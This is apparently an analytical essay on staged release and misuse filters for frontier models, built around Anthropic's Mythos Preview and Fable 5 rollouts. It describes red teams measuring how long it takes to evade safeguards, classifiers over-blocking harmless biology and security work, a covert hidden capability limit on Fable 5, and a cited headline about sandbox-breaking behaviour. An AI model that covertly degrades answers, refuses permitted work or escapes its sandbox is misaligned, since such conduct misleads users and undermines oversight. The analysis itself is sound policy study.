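Commey scores each option by its total benefits minus its total harm over time, giving later years less weight. Harm rises faster and faster as attackers' abilities pull ahead of defenders'. Opportunistic misuse adds to the harm, and publishing the weights adds a one-time loss because nobody can recall them.

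If the laboratory restricts the model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding one stays constant over time. Adversaries find them at a rate of 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of 1/0.95, or just over a year. Defenders' rate is 0.70, for an average wait of about 17 months. After one year, the groups compare like this:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the laboratory restricts the model | Gain from immediate release |
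|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0% | Nearly 100 |

Restricting access delays defenders more than strong adversaries when the adversaries find substitutes faster. But this alone doesn't justify release, because restriction delays opportunistic attackers most of all. The case for release therefore depends on how much damage those attackers would do and how much protection the excluded defenders would add.

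Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Release then adds 82 percentage points for adversaries and 22 for defenders. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, release can help them more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey shows that there is often a threshold rate at which adversaries find substitutes, above which broad release beats permanent control. This threshold is lower when many independent defenders each protect something that the others would miss. If opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is severe enough, there is no threshold and control is always better. Removable safeguards can be worthwhile because they may deter opportunists, even though strong adversaries strip them out.

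With Commey's baseline figures, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, which does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. But the figures are illustrative, and he warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed. He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent.

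These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 7.7 percent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them. Within the original ranges, its share rose from 2.5 percent where opportunistic misuse was mildest to 38.2 percent where it was worst. How quickly adversaries found substitutes had a smaller effect, moving the share from 25.3 to 12.9 percent.

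The model can't determine whether a particular developer should release. It is more useful for checking arguments for delay, since anyone who claims that a restriction gains time should be able to say who is waiting and for how long.

### How long a head start should last

A head start succeeds if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

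chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. The bracket is the chance that somebody finishes the race before the window closes. Suppose that defenders finish at a rate of 2 a year, or six months on average, and that adversaries find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95:

| Length of window | Chance of success | Gain from one more month |
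|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15 percentage points |
| 3 months | 35% | 7 |
| 6 months | 52% | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 64% | 0.8 |
| 24 months | 68% | 0.04 |
| No limit | 68% | |

The second six months add 12 percentage points to the chance of success, and all the time after the first year adds less than 4. The developer can decide when to end the window by comparing the cost of another month's delay with the value of the added chance of success. At the earlier figure of $10 million a week, a month of delay costs about $43 million. If a successful head start is worth $1 billion, another month is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 4.3 points, so the window should last about five and a half months. If success is worth ten times as much, the window should last about 15 months, only about nine months longer.

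This calculation covers only the head start. A longer window also holds back opportunistic attackers, which may justify waiting longer, but it keeps the model from everyone else who would benefit, which may justify a shorter wait.

Adversaries find a substitute before defenders finish in almost one case in three, however long the developer waits. The developer can improve those odds by helping defenders work faster. If defenders finish twice as fast, a six-month window succeeds 74 percent of the time, more often than an unlimited window at the original speed. In an extreme example from Commey, defenders finish at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, so even a one-year window succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

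Instead of ending the window on a fixed date, the developer can open access as soon as defenders finish or adversaries get a substitute. In the main example, this approach has an average wait of about four months and a 68 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent for a fixed window of five and a half months. Commey likewise recommends tying a release to milestones, such as tested patches and the share of important software they protect. But adversaries seldom announce that they have a substitute, so the developer has to watch for signs such as a rival's release of a similar model.

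Constant rates are a simplification. Defenders usually make the easy repairs first, so progress slows, and rivals become more likely to catch up over time. Both are reasons to end a long window sooner. But very short windows are worth less than shown in the table, because almost no organisation can test and install a repair within days.

Software security has a similar timing problem. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and makes the flaw public 90 days later, or about 45 days after a fix is available. In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out the best delay for society and found that software makers tend to fix flaws too slowly, and that a shorter deadline can speed them up. A rollout that waits for milestones removes that pressure, so the developer should also announce a date by which it will open access.

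### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans for a general release because it did not yet have safeguards to block the model's most dangerous uses. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, which is a sensible way to learn from a stage while taking less risk.

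In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla gave the fullest account of repairs. It had fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 with the help of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. With Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 in Firefox 150. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

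Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
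| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Even if all 629 repairs had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. Dividing the repairs made between the two dates by the average number of open flaws gives a repair rate of about 0.4 a year, compared with 2 a year in the example. At that rate, a six-month head start succeeds about 15 percent of the time, and an unlimited one 30 percent.

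That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce, and it sent many reports without having them independently checked, so some may be false alarms. Many of the flaws are also minor. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs when its detailed ledger showed 202. But the estimate is too optimistic in one respect, because a repair doesn't protect users until they install it.

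Maintainers were short of people more than time. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up. They were like an evaluation team booked for 95 percent of its time. More money for maintainers would probably have protected more software than more free use of the model would have. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them.

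On 2 June, Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). On 9 June, nine weeks after the project began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with filters on dangerous requests. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was only for vetted partners. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 offline days after its release, following a government order. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

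Nine weeks was too short for most open-source maintainers to finish their repairs, and Anthropic had tied general release to its safeguards rather than to the maintainers' progress. This is defensible if the safeguard filters work, because attackers then still lack the most dangerous abilities and the maintainers keep their head start after launch. If the filters fail, the head start ends at launch, after nine weeks. A developer in this position should report progress on both the safeguards and the repairs before it opens access.

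### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

A head start is worth more when attackers have no comparable tool. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that attackers need. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. Its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In May, 21 partner organisations published 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, but they had also spent far more on looking for them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software.

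Others were more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Security specialists interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said comparable abilities had existed for some time. Google had announced on 11 May that a major criminal group had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw.

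The disagreement matters less once finding flaws and exploiting them are treated as separate skills. Attackers already had other decent ways to find flaws, so restricting that ability mainly held back defenders outside the project. Restricting the ability to exploit flaws had a clearer benefit. A developer can release the two abilities on different schedules, for example by letting many defenders search their own code for flaws while only vetted specialists can build working attacks.

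Epoch AI's figure also gives a rough check on the adversaries' rate in the formula. If rivals on the trend would match Mythos Preview after about 7 months, an adversary with access to their models would have a rate of 12/7, or about 1.7 a year. A six-month head start would then succeed 45 percent of the time rather than 52 percent. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that downloadable models are 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cybersecurity. An adversary that depends on them would wait 11 to 14 months in total, which gives a rate of about 0.95 a year, the same as Commey's assumption. Theft would be faster, and neither delay measures what a particular adversary can do, but the range is narrow enough for planning. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

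### Pilots from the customer's side

Companies that adopt AI often move in stages too, for their own reasons. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy a system fully, run a small pilot or wait. In the next period, the company sees how good the new models are and, if it has not yet deployed, can decide whether to do so.

In Tewari's example, full deployment costs 2. In each period it earns the company's skill with AI (initially 0.8) multiplied by the model's ability (initially 1). Deploying now raises the company's skill by 0.2. A pilot earns nothing and costs 0.12, but it raises skill by 0.4 because the company designs it for learning. Earnings in the next period count for 95 percent of their value.

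Suppose the company expects ability to rise from 1 to 1.8, but a system installed today would capture only a fifth of that improvement without a costly rebuild. It would work as if ability were 1.16. Deploying now earns 0.8, costs 2 and later earns 0.95 × 1.0 × 1.16, or 1.10, for a loss of 0.10. The pilot is worth 0.12. Tewari's formulas give these results for slower and faster progress:

| Expected ability of the next models | Wait | Pilot | Deploy now, capturing a fifth of the improvement | Share the system must capture for deploying now to be best |
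|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 73% |

Faster progress can lead a company to commit later. Between the last two rows of the table, the next models become more valuable. This benefits a company that learns from a pilot and then installs the new models from scratch more than a company locked into today's system. Uncertainty about progress also favours pilots and waiting, because the company can still choose not to deploy if the new models disappoint.

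A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. In the middle row, the learning is worth about 0.22, which justifies the cost of 0.12. A polished demonstration that teaches the company nothing useful about the next model would not justify any cost.

Tewari's figures are illustrative, and he works for an investment firm that focuses on AI. He assumes that a pilot always teaches what the company expects, and the main version of his model leaves out competitors, who might make waiting costly. The model also includes only the company's own profit. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe for outsiders, and a developer shouldn't count its customers' pilots as a stage of its own safety testing.

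The model suggests that if many customers would spend the first months on pilots anyway, keeping them in a limited stage for that time sets them back less than a full delay would. It also suggests that defenders should build their systems for repairing flaws before a head start begins. Mozilla could switch to Mythos Preview easily because it had already built a system for finding, sorting and repairing flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can help other defenders build such systems with an AI model that is already public, so that they can use the whole head start for repairs.

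## Deciding how readily safeguards should block requests

After a general release, a developer can no longer choose who uses the model, so it has to limit which requests the model will answer. A classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks any that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. No cut-off separates the two perfectly, because a student's question about a toxin can look just like a poisoner's.

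### Where to put the cut-off

The rule for protecting a model that may be over a capability threshold also works for a single request. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one, the developer should block when

p > B / (B + M)

If allowing a harmful request does 9,999 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block every request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests near that threshold are harmless.

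Malicious requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier is usually wrong when it blocks something. Suppose the public sends 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 90 of those but also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests will block about 100,000 harmless requests a day, so fewer than one in a thousand of the requests it blocks will be malicious.

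The classifier blocks about 1,100 harmless requests for each malicious one it catches, so it is still better than no classifier if a missed malicious request does more than 1,100 times as much harm as a wrong block. Say a wrong block costs a user $1 in lost time, which puts the threshold at $1,100. A malicious request with a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to a $100 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $10,000, well above that threshold. Requests for spam, which might do a few dollars of harm each, fall far below it, so a similar filter against them would not be worth using.

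The developer has to choose the cut-off by looking at what each further tightening adds. The table assumes that the scores of harmless and malicious requests follow bell curves of equal width, with the average malicious score 3.6 standard deviations higher.

| Share of harmless requests blocked | Number blocked a day | Malicious requests caught, out of 100 | Extra harmless requests blocked for each extra malicious one caught |
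|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 69.5 | 140 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 89.9 | 4,400 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 97.5 | 53,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 99.0 | 330,000 |

If missing a harmful request costs $10,000 and blocking a harmless one costs $1, it is worth letting the share of harmless requests blocked rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, but not on to 5 percent. The best cut-off blocks about 0.7 percent of harmless requests. If a miss cost $100,000, the best cut-off would block 3.6 percent.

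The least certain input is the share of requests that are malicious. A developer can't count the malicious requests it misses, and attackers try to make them look ordinary. If malicious requests were ten times rarer, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher.

### Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It now diverted most biology and chemistry requests because it was worried about well-funded attackers and its models had become better at practical scientific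 work.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8, but harmless requests were blocked far more often in some subjects than in others. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a tester put 120 harmless exam questions to the model, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection among giraffes, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on chemistry and 8 of 15 on medicine. It blocked none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier was stricter on school biology than on virology, but it was clearly reacting more to the subject of a question than to its danger.

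The filter caused trouble for security professionals in practical work rather than on exam questions. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the filter had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, explains that the filters also made the model hard to assess. The testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones. When Vals AI counted blocked questions as failures, the score fell to 56 percent, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Its score on the firm's overall index fell only from 75.1 to 74.9 percent. A developer that watches only the overall average could therefore miss a filter that makes its model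 nearly useless to one profession.

Fable 5 also gave weaker answers, without telling users, when it detected work on developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this limit affected 0.03 percent of traffic, but *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes an immediate backlash. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limit would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. A day after launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible.

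The critics were right to object to secret blocks, because a user who doesn't know about a block can't rephrase the request, try another tool or report the mistake. Each false positive therefore does more harm, and the developer learns less from it.

### The July filter and the later cuts

A government order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June. It returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained after Amazon researchers reported a gap in the original. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Anthropic's tests, weaker public models could already do everything the researchers' report had demonstrated. If that is right, the stricter classifier gave little direct protection, and the extra blocks seem wasteful except insofar as they helped get the model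 back online.

Anthropic also explained that it had made the "safety margin" in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter much larger than in any earlier launch. It uses the term for requests that it blocks although it believes they are probably harmless. After the relaunch, Anthropic described how the filter should treat four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
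| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network's defences by attacking it | Block until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

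By this list, the incident response work that Lee described was benign, and Anthropic should have counted those blocks as errors.

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in testing. Users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework with far fewer interruptions. The classifier still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology.

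Fable 5.1, released in September, let users search for software flaws but not build attacks that exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that allowing these searches and using a more precise filter together reduced cybersecurity interventions by about 60 percent per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Part of that reduction came from permitting more requests, so not all of it reflects better accuracy.

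Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The reductions can't be multiplied together, because the 85 percent applies to biology fallbacks, the 60 percent to interventions in coding sessions, and the 55 percent to blocked requests in a test.

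### What Anthropic published about missed requests

Anthropic was much more precise about blocks than about misses. Its announcements gave these figures and assurances:

| Change | Requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in June | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | None in an outside test of direct requests for help with cyberattacks; no rate for biology |
| July filter | More false positives in coding, with no figure | Under 1% for the one reported technique |
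| August biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure, but the filter still "generally" triggers on harmful content |
| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session | No rate, but testers found no critical weakness |
| Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer in early tests | No rate in press coverage, but Anthropic called the safeguards as strong as before |

The missing figures matter because a developer can block fewer harmless requests either by loosening a filter or by improving it. Suppose the classifier in the worked example blocks 1 percent of harmless requests and catches 90 percent of malicious ones. The developer could cut false positives by 85 percent just by raising the cut-off, but the classifier would then catch only 74 percent of malicious requests. Or the developer could train a better classifier that separates harmless and malicious requests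 by 4.2 standard deviations instead of 3.6. Users would notice the same 85 percent drop in false positives, but the classifier would still catch 90 percent of malicious requests.

The August change, as Anthropic describes it, is closer to the second case, since the company retrained the classifier and checked that it still responded to dangerous research. But outsiders can't tell how much protection the change gave up, if any. A developer could publish the share of a fixed set of harmful test requests that its filter caught before and after a change, without revealing the requests. These figures wouldn't measure real attacks, which change as attackers learn, but they would show whether the developer had simply moved the cut-off.

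The biosecurity group SecureBio now measures both errors from outside the AI companies. Its benchmark, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37 percent of the harmless prompts at first and about 57 percent in early November. The model still failed to answer more than four in ten, so the filter's margin remained wide. These prompts include biology close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, so the failure rate for everyday questions should be much lower.

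A filter with the same miss rate can also become less adequate as models improve, because each miss does more harm. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exercise in which graders estimated that biologists would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below its next biological threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed. But a developer that loosens a filter as its model becomes more useful to attackers needs evidence that the filter has improved too.

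### Whether the wide margin was better than waiting

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad filters because better ones would have delayed it by weeks or months. Its August biology filter was ready just over eight weeks after launch. If Anthropic had held the model back until then, everyone would have had to keep using Opus 4.8. Launching early gave most users Fable 5 during that time, except for the weeks it was offline, and left biologists with roughly what they would have had anyway. The wide margin was therefore better than a delay, provided the filters stopped the dangerous requests.

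Some of the critics objected instead to unequal access, which a later launch wouldn't have fixed. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while limiting others' use of it, which would add to the company's power. Neyshabur argued that concentrating such abilities slows science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the hidden limit strengthened the claim that companies use safety to justify monopoly.

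Their argument grows stronger the longer a restriction lasts. Eight weeks of poor access to one model probably does little to concentrate power. But in November, five months after the launch of Fable 5, biologists still had to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 to use its full abilities in their field. The need to launch quickly justifies a crude filter only while the developer is building a better one. A developer that justifies a crude filter this way should announce when it will review the filter and what false-positive rate it is aiming for.

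### Better options than one cut-off for everyone

A single cut-off applies equally to a hospital's virologist and an anonymous new account. The developer can do better by learning more about the user, changing what happens after a block, or adjusting which subjects it filters most strictly.

**Verified access.** Checking who users are changes the probability that a request is malicious. In the worked example, a request right at the 1 percent cut-off has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being malicious. If vetted professionals are a hundred times less likely than the public to have bad intentions, the same request from one of them has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance, and the developer should usually answer it. Verification is most useful for high-risk dual use, where an authorised security test and a real attack may require the same steps and no classifier can reliably tell them apart from the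 text.

Anthropic has two such schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it runs with the US government. Participants get looser filters only in the field they need, so a dishonest biologist doesn't also get help with hacking.

Verification has been slow, however. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and the life sciences scheme had just enrolled its first participants. By November, both schemes had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Students and small laboratories may still find it hard to qualify. A stolen account is also more dangerous when its filters are loose, so the developer needs to keep monitoring people after approving them.

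In a milder version, Anthropic uses signals of an account's trustworthiness to reduce false positives on its Opus models, which helps people who would never fill in an application. It can also offer the capability through a narrower product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. This gives defenders much of the benefit without open access to the model.

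When a request is wrongly blocked, a visible fallback to a weaker model's answer harms the user less than a refusal. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the user $5, a wrong fallback costs 50 cents, and a missed harmful request costs $10,000 in either case. The best cut-off then blocks about 0.2 percent of harmless requests if the developer uses refusals, and about 1.2 percent if it uses fallbacks. A developer with a good fallback can therefore justify a wider margin, which partly supports Anthropic's choice in June.

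The benefit of sending blocked requests to a weaker model depends on how well that model does the job. Opus 4.8 recovered nearly all the marks lost to blocking on GPQA Diamond, but it helped less with long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of such tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent when the filter diverted the work to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may also have been harder. The weaker model must also lack the dangerous ability, so the best fallback model depends on the subject. Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

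The details of a fallback also affect how much it burdens users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Software that uses the model directly gets no fallback unless its developer sets one up. The filter also checks files and search results, so text that someone else wrote can trigger it. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those about biology, to discourage attacks on its filters. It says these categories have the fewest false positives, but a user who pays for a mistaken block is still worse off.

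**The cut-off for blocking requests should vary by subject**, because the harm from missing a malicious request and the share of requests that are malicious both vary. A missed request about pathogens could contribute to a catastrophe, while a missed request for a simple security scan may give an attacker nothing new. The subjects should also be narrow. Fable 5's launch filter treated biology as one subject and caught school exercises, while the August version separated coursework and medicine from virology and toxicology.

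A developer can improve accuracy further with a second check. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a system for Claude Opus 5 in which a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious requests to a second check. If the probe flags 5 percent of harmless requests and the second check clears nine in ten of those, the system blocks only 0.5 percent of harmless requests. The developer still has to measure how many malicious requests the second check clears.

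### Turning a filter's strength into a risk estimate

All these choices need an estimate of how much harm a filter prevents, which a count of blocked requests doesn't provide. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make such an estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's safety case is based on how much time an attacker would waste on the safeguards.

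The developer first asks specialists to write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays a red team to get the model to answer them and records how long the team needs for each answer. It adds the time lost to penalties such as account bans, which a separate team can measure. The total is the effort needed to evade the safeguards.

A model of attackers' behaviour turns that effort into harm per year:

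risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success. Safeguards reduce it because an attacker who needs E months to evade the filters must spend t + E months to get the same chance of success as t months of useful work would give without them. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk that would exist without any model.

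Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that would do $200 million of damage, and they persist for two months on average, which makes 200 months of effort. Suppose also that their chance of success rises steadily with useful work:

| Situation | Chance of success per month of effort | Successful attacks a year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.05% | 0.1 | |
| Model without safeguards | 0.5% | 1 | $180 million |
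| Evasion takes three quarters of attackers' time | 0.125% | 0.25 | $30 million |
| Evasion takes nine tenths of their time | 0.05% | 0.1 | None |

The developer can now weigh the costs and benefits of a stricter filter. Suppose its red team finds that blocking 5 percent of harmless requests instead of 1 percent would raise the share of time attackers lose to evasion from three quarters to nine tenths. That would prevent $30 million of harm a year, but it would also block 400,000 more harmless requests a day, at a cost of $146 million a year if each blocked request costs $1. The stricter filter would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did almost $1 billion of damage. An even stricter filter would bring no further benefit against this threat, because the model would already give attackers no advantage.

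The estimate also helps the developer decide how quickly it must repair a filter. Clymer and colleagues keep the red team working after release and require the developer to fix a growing risk, or restrict access, within a month. When they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards using their example figures, the yearly risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A month was therefore soon enough in that case, but it would be much too slow for an attack that needs only a few days.

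The model's main weakness is that it covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Anthropic widened its biology filter partly because it feared well-funded attackers, who can work for longer and hire specialists. A low estimate for novices therefore wouldn't justify loosening that filter. Clymer and colleagues also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

They suggest cautious assumptions as one remedy but warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. Cautious assumptions also compound. If a developer doubles each of five inputs to be safe and then multiplies them together, its estimate of harm is 32 times too high. The developer would do better to use its best estimate for each input and apply caution once, when setting the level of risk it will accept.

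## Estimating how much activity moves to less careful developers

A user whose harmless requests keep hitting a strict filter may switch to another company's model. If that company is less careful, some of the harm the filter prevents will happen there instead. This is displacement, the movement of users or development to other suppliers because one supplier is more cautious. Developers often cite it as a reason for smaller safety margins. Sometimes it is a good reason, but a developer should first estimate how much displacement would cancel out the benefit of its current margin.

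### The break-even test

Suppose a developer's model causes 10 serious harms per million uses without a margin and 4 with one, while a rival's model causes 15. If a share d of the developer's use moves to the rival, those million uses now cause 4 × (1 − d) + 15 × d harms. The margin helps overall as long as the total stays below 10, which means

d < (10 − 4) / (15 − 4) = 55 percent

The top of the fraction is the harm the margin removes, and the bottom is the gap between the rival and the protected model. The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is:

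| Harms per million uses at the rival | Share of use that can move before the margin does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 8 | All of it |
| 15 | 55% |
| 25 | 29% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 6% |

In the top row, the rival is safer than the developer was without its margin, so the margin can't be harmful however many users switch. In the bottom row, the margin becomes harmful if one user in sixteen switches.

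Only people who leave because of the margin count towards d, so someone who would have switched anyway for a lower price doesn't. Someone who gives up on AI instead of switching causes no harm elsewhere, but the developer should count the benefit they lose against the margin.

A margin can pass this test and still be too large. Suppose the margin has moved 10 percent of use to the rival with 15 harms per million, so that the overall rate is 5.1 per million. The developer then tightens its filter further, which lowers its own rate from 4 to 3.5 but moves another 5 percent of use to the rival. The overall rate rises to 5.2, so the last addition increased harm, even though the whole margin is still far better than none.

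The test also assumes that the people who leave are typical users, but attackers aren't typical. Suppose 10 attackers would each cause one harm, and the safeguards stop six of them. Those six have the strongest reason to try elsewhere. If they all turn to the rival and half succeed, the margin has prevented three harms instead of six, even though traffic has hardly changed. Conversely, thousands of students might leave over an overly broad biology filter without adding any harm. A developer should therefore estimate separately where its attackers and its ordinary users would go. Commey's model of restricted access similarly distinguishes strong adversaries, who soon find substitutes, from opportunists, who mostly don't.

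The estimate of harm from a rival's model depends on how capable the model is as well as how careful the rival is. An unfiltered model that can't write a working attack may be less dangerous than a well-guarded model that can.

### Losing influence as well as users

A cautious developer that falls far enough behind may also lose influence over research and rules, because it can no longer study the most capable models and legislators may stop asking for its advice. Losing this influence can matter more than losing users.

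Suppose a developer handles a fifth of all use, and its safety margin cuts its own harm from 10 to 4 per million. That lowers the average across the whole market by 1.2 per million. If the developer also persuades its rivals to adopt a safeguard that cuts their harm from 15 to 13 per million, the market average falls by another 1.6, so its influence prevents more harm than its margin does.

Influence is much harder to measure than traffic, and a developer has a strong incentive to overestimate its own. It should name the research or rule it expects to lose and explain why a delay of a few weeks would cause that loss. A safety margin can also increase a developer's influence, because a company that has run a safeguard at scale can show others that it works.

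### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

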